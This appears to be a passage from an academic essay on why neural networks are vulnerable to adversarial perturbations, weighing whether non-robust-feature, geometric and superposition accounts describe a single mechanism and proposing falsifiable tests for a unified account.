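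The best case for a single cause is that the accounts describe the same mechanism at different levels. Suppose a pattern predicts the class well but varies little from one image to the next. In the data, this pattern is a non-robust feature. A network has to give it a large weight to use it, which makes the network's internal representation very sensitive to the pattern. The decision boundary then passes close to the images in the pattern's direction. These are three descriptions of the same fact, so it would be a mistake to choose between them as explanations.

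Ilyas and colleagues connected the levels of data and geometry in 2019. They attributed vulnerability to non-robust features and, in a simple setting, also traced it to a mismatch between the distances people care about and the geometry of the data.

Stevinson and colleagues add an explanation at the level of representation. The perturbation their formula predicts follows the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores, as in the linear account, and is perpendicular to the boundary between those classes. Its entries depend on how the classes overlap inside the network, which in turn depends on correlations in the training data. The authors therefore present superposition as complementing the older accounts. But unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they hold that whether a feature is robust depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile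 in another.

Menn and colleagues' averages would also fit, because averaging over many networks would keep mainly the part of a perturbation that the data determine.

Such an account could fit any successful perturbation, because they all cross a boundary and change a representation, and can therefore be described at these levels afterwards. To show that there is one mechanism, the account would have to make predictions that could fail.

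The account should predict from the training data alone which features or classes will overlap. This is largely possible for Stevinson and colleagues' networks when the classes form a ring, but for photographs the researchers measured the overlaps after training. The account should then use the predicted overlaps to derive the perturbation for a new image and the rate at which that perturbation will transfer to another network.

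A unified account should also predict how large a perturbation needs to be. Stevinson and colleagues' formula gives only a direction, and the available evidence on size is unfavourable. Widening the final layer of their transformers greatly reduced the overlap between classes but hardly improved accuracy under attack. The account would have to explain how the remaining sensitivity arises in earlier layers and how much each layer contributes.

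Changes at one level should have calculable effects at the others. If researchers reduced the overlap between two classes without changing the data, the boundary between those classes should move away from the images by the amount the account specifies. If the boundary moved but the overlap stayed the same, something other than the overlap would have moved it.

The strictest test of a unified account is to take a successful perturbation, subtract the part that the account predicts from the data, and rescale the remainder to the original size. If there were only one mechanism, the remainder should do no more harm than random noise. Nakkiran's perturbations and the proofs about untrained weights suggest that it would often do much more, at least to the network it came from. A unified account is more likely to hold if it covers only the perturbations that transfer between independently trained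 networks, since random starting weights can't explain those.
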